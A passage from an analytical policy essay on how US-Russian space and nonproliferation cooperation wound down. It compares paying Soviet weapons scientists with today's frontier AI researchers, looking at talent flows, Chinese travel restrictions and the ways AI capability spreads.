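The two countries could not separate so easily on the space station, because each side of it depends on the other's equipment. Solar panels on the American side supply much of the Russian side's electricity. American gyroscopes normally keep the station pointing in the right direction, and Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit. Russian engines also move the station away from debris and raise its orbit, which the American side would have trouble maintaining alone.

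Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, pointed to this dependence in February 2022, when he asked who would keep the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. NASA and Roscosmos kept running the station together. On 30 March, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei returned to Earth in a Soyuz with two Russian crewmates, as planned. In July the agencies agreed to exchange seats without payment. Later that month Rogozin's successor said that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but Russia later committed to staying until 2028.

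The exchanges put at least one American on the Soyuz and one Russian on the Crew Dragon. If an accident grounds one vehicle or a crew has to leave early, each side of the station should still have someone aboard who can run it. NASA confirmed in November 2026 that it had extended the arrangement. Its spokesman said the exchanges ensured that the station had people trained for essential maintenance and spacewalks, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026). NASA no longer needs Soyuz to reach the station, but it still values it as a backup.

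NASA has also reduced its dependence on Russian propulsion. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit in June 2022, and a SpaceX Dragon did so in 2024. NASA first planned to use Russian Progress ships for the station's final descent, but in 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a vehicle for the task for up to $843 million. These steps do not fully replace the Russian engines in daily operation.

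Relying on a partner's rockets also means being exposed to its equipment failures. In November 2025 a Soyuz launch damaged the only pad at Baikonur that Russia was then using to send crews to the station. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) linked to news that Roscosmos had finished the repairs, and described tension between Roscosmos and NASA over air leaks on the ageing station. According to Sputnik's *Baikonur Cosmodrome*, a crewed Soyuz left Baikonur on 14 July 2026 with a NASA astronaut aboard, and a Progress cargo ship followed in November.

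The July 2026 agreement extended joint operations from 2028 to 2030. According to RIA Novosti's *Баканов прокомментировал просьбу США о продлении работы МКС* (2026), Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov said in October that the Americans had asked for the extra time and that the station would come down in 2031 or 2032. That is later than the 2030 date in NASA's earlier plans, and NASA's legal exemption expires at the end of 2030, so Congress might have to extend it again.

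Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said that the partners were discussing operating the International Space Station until 2032 and that Russia still planned to start assembling its own station in 2028, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). If Russia keeps to that schedule, it will have somewhere else to send its crews before the joint station closes, but the Service Module's long delays in the 1990s are a reason to doubt the date.

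### Cooperation preserved, or penalties avoided

The space station partnership survived both the annexation of Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine, while other joint work did not. Boeing was able to move its design work out of Moscow within months of the invasion, and ULA stopped buying Russian engines once it had enough of them and a replacement on the way. The station was the one large project that neither side could leave without endangering its own half, and both governments have kept extending it. This suggests that mutual dependence helped preserve the partnership, although both countries also wanted to keep using a costly laboratory in orbit.

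Critics can cite much of the same history. Congress exempted NASA's payments to Russia in 2005 although Russian sales to Iran had not stopped. In 2014 three American departments cleared payments to a mostly state-owned Russian company, and over the next two years Congress raised its limit on Russian rocket engines from five to 18. In each case the United States needed a Russian product and had no replacement ready.

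The protection covered only a few suppliers and did not stop the United States from sanctioning Rogozin or, later, much of the Russian economy. An immediate ban on the engines would also have been a poor penalty, since it could have cost the Pentagon billions of dollars and Russia only hundreds of millions. But the space partnership was supposed to give Russia something to lose if its companies sold missile technology. On that point the critics have the better argument, because the threat to withhold payments had lost its force by 2005.

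Ending its dependence on Russian rockets did not give the United States back the leverage it had in 1993, because it had also stopped being a customer. In December 2025 Bakanov said that Roscosmos was discussing engine sales to India and licensed production there, according to The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India*. Earlier talks with India and China had reportedly centred on the RD-170 family, from which Energomash developed the RD-180. Washington now has much less business to offer or withdraw than it did when it stopped the earlier transfer to India. It also has less reason to object to a new deal with India, which joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2016, though this does not apply to China, which is not a member.

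### Safeguards and their costs

A second supplier gives the most protection, but it takes years to develop and can fail, so a buyer that wants two working suppliers may need to fund three. NASA funded both Boeing and SpaceX so that it would not depend on one company. It paid Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep it in the programme, and NASA's Office of Inspector General considered $187 million of that unnecessary. Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in 2024 but returned without them because of technical problems. The office now lists dependence on a single launch provider among the space station's problems.

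Stockpiling is a cheaper way to prepare for a cut-off. At the original price, 20 RD-180 engines would have cost about $200 million, far less than the $2.5 billion that the existing stock would have saved in a cut-off. But a stockpile only gives the buyer time to find a replacement, and the Air Force put off finding one for much of that time. The buyer also needs spare parts and people who can service the product without the seller. Some products can't be stored for long. A Soyuz, which serves as a lifeboat for the space station, can normally stay docked there for only 200 days, so NASA could not have protected itself by buying several years' worth in advance.

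Licensed production gives the buyer the skill to make the product itself. The estimate of $500 million to $800 million for an American RD-180 production line looks reasonable compared with the costs the Pentagon faced in 2014, but the line had to be ready before the crisis. Mitchell's group considered setting one up in 2014 feasible but thought that doing so would no longer improve the situation.

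Moving production abroad would also have taken work from the Russian engineers whom the contract was meant to keep employed. A buyer could limit that loss by building only enough engines under license to maintain the skill at home, and continuing to order most of them from the original factory. It would then pay for two factories when one could meet the demand.

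## Ending the programmes and reckoning with the hopes of integration

The space station has outlasted most other joint work between Russia and the West. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, and in 2012 it refused to renew the agreement behind the Nunn–Lugar programmes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western universities, laboratories and companies ended much of what remained.

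### What supporters hoped for beyond nonproliferation

Many supporters of joint science hoped it would not only keep weapons knowledge in Russia but also tie influential Russians to Western institutions and make another confrontation less likely. In April 1993, two days before he met Yeltsin in Vancouver, President Clinton called for a strategic alliance with Russian reform. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997 and began its exchanges with its Russian counterparts, has long argued that trust between the two countries' scientists made both countries safer. The ISTC's larger goals also included helping the former Soviet states move to a market economy, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

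Integration was a much harder goal for the grants to achieve than nonproliferation. Nonproliferation required only that warhead designers not help countries such as Iran, so it could succeed even if they stayed in Sarov and built new weapons for Russia. Integration also required Russian scientists to value their Western ties and to have some influence over their own government.

Soviet scientists once had that influence, as Lisa Bergstrom describes in WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Leading physicists helped persuade Moscow to support the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In 1986 the Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites to show that outsiders could verify a complete ban. Half of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had worked as scientists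 or engineers.

Bergstrom argues that by 2011 power had passed to veterans of the security services and wealthy businessmen, who took little notice of scientists. She acknowledges that a politician's technical training is a crude measure of scientists' influence. But if she is right about the trend, the grants were building friendships with scientists who were losing influence over Russian policy.

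### Planning an exit too late

Before the first payment, a donor can decide what would show that an institute no longer needs help. The donor can then pass costs to the host government in stages while the institute finds paying customers to replace the grants. The donors in Russia tried all of this, but most started late.

The ISTC's members agreed to plan for the institutes' independence in January 2007, nearly 13 years after the centre opened. The target was for an institute to get less than 10 percent of its revenue from the ISTC. The ISTC (2010) later drew up criteria that also covered outside research funding, commercial products and working relationships with foreign experts, and an institute had to meet most of them. These were reasonable tests of whether an institute could support itself, but a prosperous institute can still sell a design to Iran, so they were poor tests of whether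 its knowledge was safe.

The members invited nine institutes to take part, and seven completed plans. By December 2009 only two were carrying theirs out, according to ISTC's *Sustainability Planning and Implementation* (2009). The centre had suggested that each plan might bring up to $1 million in support, so institutes wrote their plans to get the money. Donors could also keep funding an institute after it completed its plan.

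The State Department had started earlier. It counted 16 institutes or groups of scientists as "graduated" into self-supporting work in 2003, 24 in 2004, 27 in 2005 and 31 in 2006, according to the US government's *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*. The department was working with 473 institutes in 2006, so about 7 percent had graduated if the yearly figures are running totals, or about 21 percent (98 in all) if each covers a single year. The same assessment found that the department needed to do more to show that the scientists remained in peaceful work.

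An institute that had graduated from one programme could still receive money from another. The State Department considered the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow, to have graduated in fiscal 2003. GAO found that the Energy Department then funded six new projects there and at a related company. The Energy Department also expanded its programme to Iraq and Libya, partly to keep it relevant. By May 2007 the department had spent about $934,000 on Libya, 97 percent of which went to American laboratories.

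By then Russia could have paid more of the cost. Its foreign debt had fallen from about 96 percent of gross domestic product in 1999 to about 5 percent in 2007. But an aide to Representative John Shimkus told UPI that the Energy Department did not appear to have asked Russia to help pay for the department's programme for weapons scientists.

American officials prepared more carefully to hand Russia responsibility for guarding nuclear materials. They trained Russians to run the projects and encouraged the use of Russian equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine*. Even so, GAO was unsure in 2007 whether Russia would maintain the security systems the United States had paid for.

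### Russia leaves the ISTC

Russia decided to leave the ISTC before the donors had finished planning their own exit. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the withdrawal on 11 August 2010, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The Astana Times' *ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015* reports that Moscow gave no official reason at the time. In 2011, The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* quoted Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had helped negotiate the centre's founding, as saying that "the mission has been accomplished".

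The announcement left more than 340 projects in doubt until June 2011, when Russia agreed to let every approved project finish. The Moscow office stopped work in July 2015. Scientists therefore had several years to find other funding, far longer than Boeing's and Intel's engineers had in 2022.

Kazakhstan offered to host the centre, and its headquarters moved to Astana. In December 2015 the members signed an agreement to continue, and the ISTC now works worldwide on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to the ISTC's *Fact Sheet*, its current projects include preparing hospitals and emergency services in Southeast Asia for emergencies of these kinds.

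Some of the ISTC's research has little connection with weapons. In December 2025 its board approved three Japanese-funded projects: a study of how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination in Kazakhstan, and work on producing hydrogen in Tajikistan and Armenia. The board met again in Armenia in October 2026, and in November the ISTC helped run a conference in Kyrgyzstan on diseases that spread from animals to people.

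The centre also reaches far fewer scientists than it once did. In 2005 alone it paid nearly 25,000 people across the former Soviet Union. In Kazakhstan, it has involved about 1,500 scientists and other experts over ten years, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025).

Russia now accuses the ISTC of taking part in a biological weapons programme. The ISTC denies this and says Russia approved the same biological projects when it sat on the board. Russia hosted 206 of the centre's biotechnology projects, worth $86 million. Russian staff also helped manage the projects, so Moscow had ample opportunity to object at the time.

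The ISTC's sister centre in Ukraine has lost its largest early donor, the United States. In January 2026 the US government put the centre on a list of international organisations it would leave (Federal Register, 2026). The ISTC was not on the list.

### The end of Nunn–Lugar

In October 2012 Russia said it would not extend the Nunn–Lugar agreement, which provided the legal basis for American work at its weapons sites. AFP's *Russia says wants end to US arms disposal plan* (2012) noted that the Kremlin had asked an American democracy programme to leave weeks earlier. A Russian diplomat quoted by TASS called the agreement "discriminatory", and officials worried it gave the United States too much sensitive information. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain*, the Foreign Ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework", so it had not ruled out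 a new agreement.

The two governments signed a narrower agreement on 14 June 2013, three days before the old one expired. According to Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*, American work on nuclear security could continue, but Russia would pay for destroying its own missiles and chemical weapons. The old agreement had protected the United States and its contractors from almost all liability for accidents in Russia. Under the new one, Russia could begin legal proceedings if the two sides failed to settle a claim within 90 days.

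Cooperation shrank further after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States suspended joint work on nuclear energy that April, and Russia withdrew from a related research agreement in October 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from US nuclear cooperation*. That month Russia also suspended an agreement under which both countries were to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium.

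### Foundations, universities and the Moon

| Joint work | Who ended it | When |
|---|---|---|
| ISTC in Russia | Russia | Decision in 2010; office closed in 2015 |
| Original Nunn–Lugar agreement | Russia | Refused renewal in 2012; expired in 2013 |
| MacArthur and Soros foundations in Russia | Russian pressure and a ban | 2015 |
| MIT's partnership with Skoltech | MIT | February 2022 |
| CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia | CERN | November 2024 |

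Western foundations had supported Russian scholars since the early 1990s. In 2015 a new law let prosecutors ban foreign organisations they considered "undesirable". The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, closed its Moscow office that year after Russian senators named it as a candidate for a ban. In November prosecutors banned two of George Soros's foundations.

Russia had also tried to buy the kind of partnership Western donors once provided. In 2011 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to help create Skoltech, a research university at Skolkovo, the technology centre that Medvedev was promoting outside Moscow. Russia paid MIT for its help, which avoided the problem of pride about accepting charity, but suspicion was still an obstacle, in the United States as well as in Russia. In 2014 an FBI official in Boston warned local companies that Skolkovo might give Russia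 access to sensitive technology. MIT ended the partnership on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. That August the United States sanctioned Skoltech, citing its work with Russian defence companies.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, moved more slowly. It let its agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, which affected about 500 specialists from Russian institutions. It kept a separate agreement with the international nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, so some Russian physicists could continue.

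In space, Russia looked for a new partner well before 2022. In 2017 it agreed with NASA to study a station near the Moon, but Rogozin later complained that the American lunar programme gave Russia too small a role. In March 2021 Russia and China agreed to build a lunar research station together. Russia was still a full partner in the International Space Station and depended on American equipment there, but that had not committed it to joining the next American project.

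### Treason charges for international work

Russia has also prosecuted scientists who worked with foreigners. Many of the accused studied hypersonic flight (faster than five times the speed of sound), which has uses in missiles. T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026) identifies eleven defendants in these cases, several of them in their seventies.

Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, of a mechanics institute in Novosibirsk, were sentenced in 2024 to 14 and 15 years in prison. The journalist Mark Trevelyan reported that in May 2026 a court convicted their colleague Valery Zvegintsev, 82, and Vladislav Galkin, 71, who had written papers with Zvegintsev. Both had pleaded not guilty. Supporters of the accused scientists say the security services had cleared their publications and conference trips in advance.

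In 2023, their colleagues at the institute published a rare open letter that blamed the charges on conference talks, journal articles and international projects. Another physicist, Valery Golubkin, received a 12-year sentence the same year. According to The Insider, his lawyer told reporters that the case rested on publicly available reports for a project with a European institute.

Officially, Shiplyuk's crime was passing secrets to China. The human rights group Memorial thinks he was probably prosecuted for his part in Transhyberian, a joint project with European researchers. It argues that investigators often name China because Russian scientists now have little contact with the West. Outsiders can't check these claims because the authorities keep the evidence secret. Some defendants may have revealed something sensitive, but the number of cases and the age of many defendants make the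 colleagues' account plausible.

The arrests have continued. In July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered a space researcher detained on treason charges, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026). In September a court sentenced Nikolai Zyuzev, a professor with Russian and Canadian citizenship, to seven years. Prosecutors said he had used foreign grants to prepare a project against Russia's sovereignty, as Meduza's *Russia sentences professor with dual Russian-Canadian citizenship to seven years for treason* (2026) reported.

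The known accusations concern later work, not ISTC grants, but they show how far official attitudes have changed. The ISTC wanted Russian scientists to work with foreign colleagues, publish openly and travel to conferences, and those activities can now help to put a scientist in prison.

### Why Russia turned away

Russia renewed the Nunn–Lugar agreement in 1999 and 2006 but not in 2012. Any explanation for its withdrawal has to account for that change.

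Economic recovery explains Russia's exit from the ISTC well. Russia needed the money in 1999, but by 2011 it held almost $500 billion in currency reserves. WMD Junction adds that Rosatom, the successor to the Ministry of Atomic Energy, was winning contracts for power stations abroad and had come to see coordinating ISTC projects as a burden. Pride was another reason to leave, since officials increasingly saw foreign aid as a reminder of past weakness. Relations with Washington were fairly good when Russia left. The two countries had signed a nuclear arms treaty four months earlier, and Russia had supported new UN sanctions against Iran.

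The security services' suspicion is well documented, but it was not new. Even before the ISTC opened, Russian parliamentarians feared that it would shelter spies. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that the FBI and its Russian counterpart both worried that scientists would reveal secrets, but that the Russians considered the risk greater. This suspicion probably had more effect once Russia no longer needed the money and former security officers had more power.

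Donors gave Russia some grounds for resentment. American inspectors could visit Russian weapons sites, but Russians had no equal access in the United States because Russia was not paying for work there. In 2009 the ISTC's staff recommended breaking down "the perception of funder/beneficiary". Russia's willingness to sign the 2013 agreement, which had fairer liability rules, suggests that better terms could have saved some cooperation. Equal treatment would probably not have reopened the defence ministry's sites, where secrecy mattered more.

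Some direct evidence supports NATO enlargement as a cause of the programmes' end. When President Vladimir Putin suspended the plutonium agreement in 2016, he sent parliament a bill with conditions for resuming it. One was that the United States reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO since September 2000. But Russia renewed the Nunn–Lugar agreement shortly after NATO admitted three former Soviet allies in March 1999, and renewed it again two years after NATO admitted seven more countries in 2004. Enlargement may have worsened relations without being enough to end the programmes by itself.

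Putin's decisions best explain the later breaks. MIT and CERN ended their agreements because he had invaded Ukraine, and his government passed the law against foreign foundations. His decisions explain less about Russia's 2010 decision to leave the ISTC, because Medvedev was president then, although Putin was still powerful as prime minister. Russia's recovery and pride probably explain most of the departures before 2014, and war most of those after.

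### What failed integration says about nonproliferation

Keeping individual scientists from taking their knowledge abroad mostly did not depend on making Russia friendly, so the invasion of Ukraine does not show that the whole effort failed. Once the Russian state began to recover and paid its weapons designers regularly, they had less reason to look for work in Iran, whatever Russia's relations with NATO. Officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said that staff were getting paid and were unlikely to leave for hostile countries.

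The environmental group Bellona (2008) considered the Energy Department's programme an apparent success because little nuclear know-how had spread from Russia to countries hostile to the United States. The later hostility between Moscow and Washington does not show whether the grants limited that spread.

Russia and the United States also kept working together against the spread of weapons, a danger they shared, despite some serious quarrels. Their cooperation continued largely without interruption after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the two countries were still leading the effort to destroy Syria's chemical weapons.

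Hostility matters more for transfers that the Russian government itself approves, which grants could never prevent. Russia has much less reason for restraint now that most joint projects have ended, and it probably helped North Korea with the Hwasong-18 missile, which may be an early result. In this respect, the failure of integration also set back nonproliferation.

It also strengthens an old objection to the grants. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Moscow Times in 2011 that by supporting weapons institutes, the ISTC had probably undone any good it did. Ryan answered that those institutes were a much smaller threat than the programmes of Iran and North Korea, and that the United States and Russia were "not on the verge of war", but this answer has been less reassuring since 2022.

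The funding was small compared with Russia's own military spending. Even the ISTC's highest estimate of what Russia received, $1.5 billion over two decades, is about 0.2 percent of the $700 billion rearmament drive that Russia had begun by 2011. But the grants helped the institutes more than this comparison suggests, because much of the money arrived in the 1990s, when the state could hardly pay their staff. Without it, some teams that now work on Russian weapons might have broken up, and some of their members might then have gone abroad.

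## Comparing today's AI researchers with the Soviet weapons scientists

Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home made sense under six conditions, though some of them held only partly even in Russia:

- few people had the dangerous knowledge, and a donor could find out who they were
- they needed money
- buyers more dangerous than their own government wanted them
- their government let foreigners pay them
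- the civilian work took time away from the dangerous work
- the knowledge was mainly in people, so it stayed where they stayed

The same conditions apply to any similar offer in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The obvious candidates are China's leading researchers, who work for the main rival of the United States.

### How many people matter

In 1992 Robert Gates put the number of Soviet nuclear weapons designers at 1,000 to 2,000. AI research is a much larger field. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), cites a count of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced a more select group, the 10,280 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine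 learning conference.

Most AI researchers have never trained a frontier model. A large training run occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months, so only a few companies can pay for one. The people who have made the main decisions in such a run probably number in the hundreds, although that is a guess.

Today's AI researchers are easier to identify than Soviet weapons designers were, because many sign papers and some companies publish lists of contributors. The Economist used one such list to calculate that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. The Chinese authorities also appear to know which researchers matter most, since they choose people for travel restrictions by the importance of their work and not by seniority alone, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. A foreign sponsor would therefore find it easier than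 the ISTC did to decide whom to approach.

### Pay, and who else is bidding

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ACS that American companies were offering "sport star salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". Only a few researchers can be earning that much, but $10 million would have let the ISTC pay more than 4,000 senior scientists in Russia to work half-time for a year. The ISTC's total spending by 2009, about $815 million, would cover eight salaries of $100 million.

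Chinese laboratories may not match the highest American offers, but they belong to a growing industry. Ma called the industry "formidable" and named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as examples, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Their engineers are not going seven months without wages, as some Soviet weapons scientists did. The ISTC's typical $190 a month mattered in Arzamas-16 because the alternative was often nothing, but a grant of that kind would not influence a leading AI researcher in either country.

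The potential employers also differ. In 1992 the American and Russian governments both had reasons to keep missile engineers out of North Korea. The companies competing for a leading Chinese AI researcher are mostly American or Chinese. An American official worried about Chinese AI would see the researcher's current employer as the danger, while a Chinese official would worry about an offer from a California company. The two governments don't agree on which employers should be kept from hiring these researchers.

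This also changes what counts as success. The ISTC achieved its aim whenever a weapons scientist stayed at home, but if the United States wants to slow Chinese AI, a talented researcher who stays in Beijing makes that harder.

### Where researchers train and work

More of them are staying. The figures below come from Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and by 凤凰网.

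| Group | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Top researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-trained conference authors working in China | 57% | 69% |

Nearly 60 percent of the 2025 group took their first degree in China, compared with 13 percent in the United States. If 69 percent of the Chinese-trained researchers stayed, they make up about 41 percent of the whole group. That is also the share of the group working in China, so almost all of China's top researchers took their first degree there. The other Chinese-trained researchers, roughly 18 percent of the group, work abroad. If most of them are in the United States, they could be about half of the top researchers there. Half the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory also came from China.

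Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who can build frontier models. 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, warned that a similar chart showed a trend in research, not a country's overall strength in AI. Companies also keep their most valuable methods secret, so some of the most important researchers may publish little. Ganguli's study of the Soros grants could likewise miss weapons designers who published little.

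Chinese researchers already established in the United States have mostly stayed there. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019, 87 were still doing research at such institutions six years later, according to a New York Times article reposted by Low (2025). Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), who made the count, describe American strength in AI as enduring and "built on Chinese talent" in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*. This finding is consistent with the falling American share if older researchers keep their American jobs while younger ones increasingly start their careers in China.

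Other evidence on younger people supports the same conclusion. ICAS, a think tank on US-China relations, cites a survey in which Chinese science and engineering students in America were roughly split between staying and going home. A decade earlier, 87 percent had stayed. ICAS also reports that the number of scientists leaving the United States each year rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and that the share going to China rose from 48 to 67 percent, so the number moving to China grew from about 430 a year to about 1,750. These figures are not limited to AI.

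Few AI researchers move to China. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one who had moved from the United States to China, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China has tried to change this with a visa for scientists and generous research grants.

American policy has probably encouraged some of the departures. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, and an order from Trump's first term still limits the entry of Chinese graduate students. Ma wants the government to revoke it. ICAS also cites a survey of 1,304 American-based scientists of Chinese descent, taken after the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. Of these, 72 percent felt unsafe doing academic research, and 61 percent had thought about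 moving abroad. Like Ball and Gerber's survey in Russia, this survey recorded intentions and did not measure how many scientists left.

Simon (2026) argues that cutting educational exchange risks harming the American supply of talent more than it harms China, because the United States has been so good at keeping the best Chinese students. The 87 researchers who stayed are evidence for this. They also show that letting a rival's experts come and work in the United States is already a very effective way to bring them into American projects.

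### Governments that would say no

Russia was slow to approve the ISTC but helped to found it. Russia also let most people who knew state secrets emigrate if they appealed. China, by contrast, has been getting more restrictive.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on employees of state companies and on scientists in sensitive fields, but rarely on people in private business. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that summarised Bloomberg's report of 28 September, added that officials planned to extend the restrictions to more people.

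Under State Council rules that took effect on 15 September, China may stop people from leaving the country if they break its rules on technology exports and the authorities think the breach endangers industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

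Most of what outsiders know about the travel list comes from anonymous sources, who described a system of approvals rather than a complete ban. It is unclear how often officials refuse. The case of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, is better documented. Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion, but in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale, and Meta has since begun to separate the two businesses. The authorities also reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. If China will not accept an ordinary purchase of a company that had already moved abroad, it is unlikely to let a foreign government pay engineers at DeepSeek.

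The United States would also be an obstacle, since it already bans some American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI. A sponsor would need permission from two governments, both of which have been tightening their rules.

The Chinese limits could also backfire. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work at home and a life abroad. Some may leave before they are important enough to appear on a list.

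### Civilian work that uses the same skill

A nuclear weapons designer who spent half the year on medical lasers had less time to work on warheads. The ISTC could not control what the designer did for the rest of the year, but it could at least tell civilian work from weapons work.

This is much harder in frontier AI because one model can do many jobs. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai sells GLM-5.3 as a general model, but it leads the models that anyone can download in a comparison of cybersecurity skills. Researchers with a grant to build a better medical assistant or coding tool would use most of the same skills they would need to make a model better at finding ways into a computer network. If the grant came with access to chips, it would probably speed up the work that worried the sponsor. Civilian research can also train people who go on to run Chinese AI companies, as many former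 employees of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory now do.

Some work, such as studying old models or applying small ones to biology, takes researchers away from improving frontier models. But a company competing at the frontier has little reason to release its best researchers for such work, and they may have little interest in doing it.

### The skill of running a large training run

The best argument that AI resembles the Soviet case concerns tacit knowledge. The team behind a large model has to choose the mix of training data, the size of the model and hundreds of settings. It tests these choices in small experiments and then judges which results will hold for a model a hundred times larger. During training, chips fail, and the model's error rate may suddenly jump. The team must then decide whether to wait, return to an earlier saved version or change the data. Papers describe some of these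 problems, but engineers learn to recognise them mainly by working on training runs.

Very few people get that practice. An engineer cannot rehearse a $100 million training run at home any more than a bomb designer could rehearse a nuclear test. There may not be many more people who have led the largest AI training runs than the fifty or so top bomb designers America had in the Cold War. If only the people who have led those runs know how to make the next model work, their choice of employer matters a great deal.

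Publishing a model does not transfer this skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases of downloadable models, and none included the full recipe for its training data. A company that downloads one gets a finished product but still has to learn how to build its successor. North Korean engineers would have been in a similar position if they had received a crate of Soviet rocket engines.

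Other teams have learned quickly, which weakens the argument. An American weapons designer needed about ten years of training. By contrast, many of China's best AI specialists developed their skills after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly at Chinese technology companies, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In less than four years these companies were producing models close to the American ones. The skill of training models may be tacit, but several Chinese teams already have it, so an offer to a few individuals would come too late to keep it out of China. Such an offer could still matter for a country that has the money and chips to train large models but has never done so.

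### How capability spreads when nobody moves

Even perfect control over researchers would leave four other routes open.

Published papers are the oldest way AI expertise spreads. Anyone can read the work of the 10,280 NeurIPS authors, and a good engineer can reproduce many of their methods without meeting them.

A company can also publish an open-weight model, which lets anyone download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users need suitable computers but not the expertise of the people who trained the model. They can also continue training it on their own data and weaken its built-in refusals. The Soviet case had no close parallel, because a model, unlike a stolen engine, can be copied without limit.

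A third method is distillation, in which a company sends thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies. The weaker model picks up part of the stronger one's ability, although its developers never see how the original was built. InternetUA reported that in September 2026 China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Passing on requests is one way to collect replies for distillation, but it does not prove that distillation took place.

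Finally, someone can steal the parameters or the plans. An employee can do this without leaving his job, as a Soviet clerk could by selling a drawing. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to The New Indian Express, the United States and China have accused each other of stealing the capabilities of AI models.

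The delay between the best closed models and the best open ones roughly indicates how long a capability stays exclusive. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index of many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters became public on 4 November 2026, matched the score of a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

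Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI averaged the gap since January 2026 on its own general index, and Mozilla estimated it from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, including eight private ones whose questions model developers could not see.

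| Comparison | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo), same date | 177 days | Raschka |
| Average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

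The last two rows suggest that familiar public tests make open models look better than they are. Raschka also points out that closed laboratories may reach a score privately before they release anything, so open models could be more than three months behind the laboratories' best internal models. Together, the estimates suggest that open models catch up with a closed model roughly three to ten months after its release.

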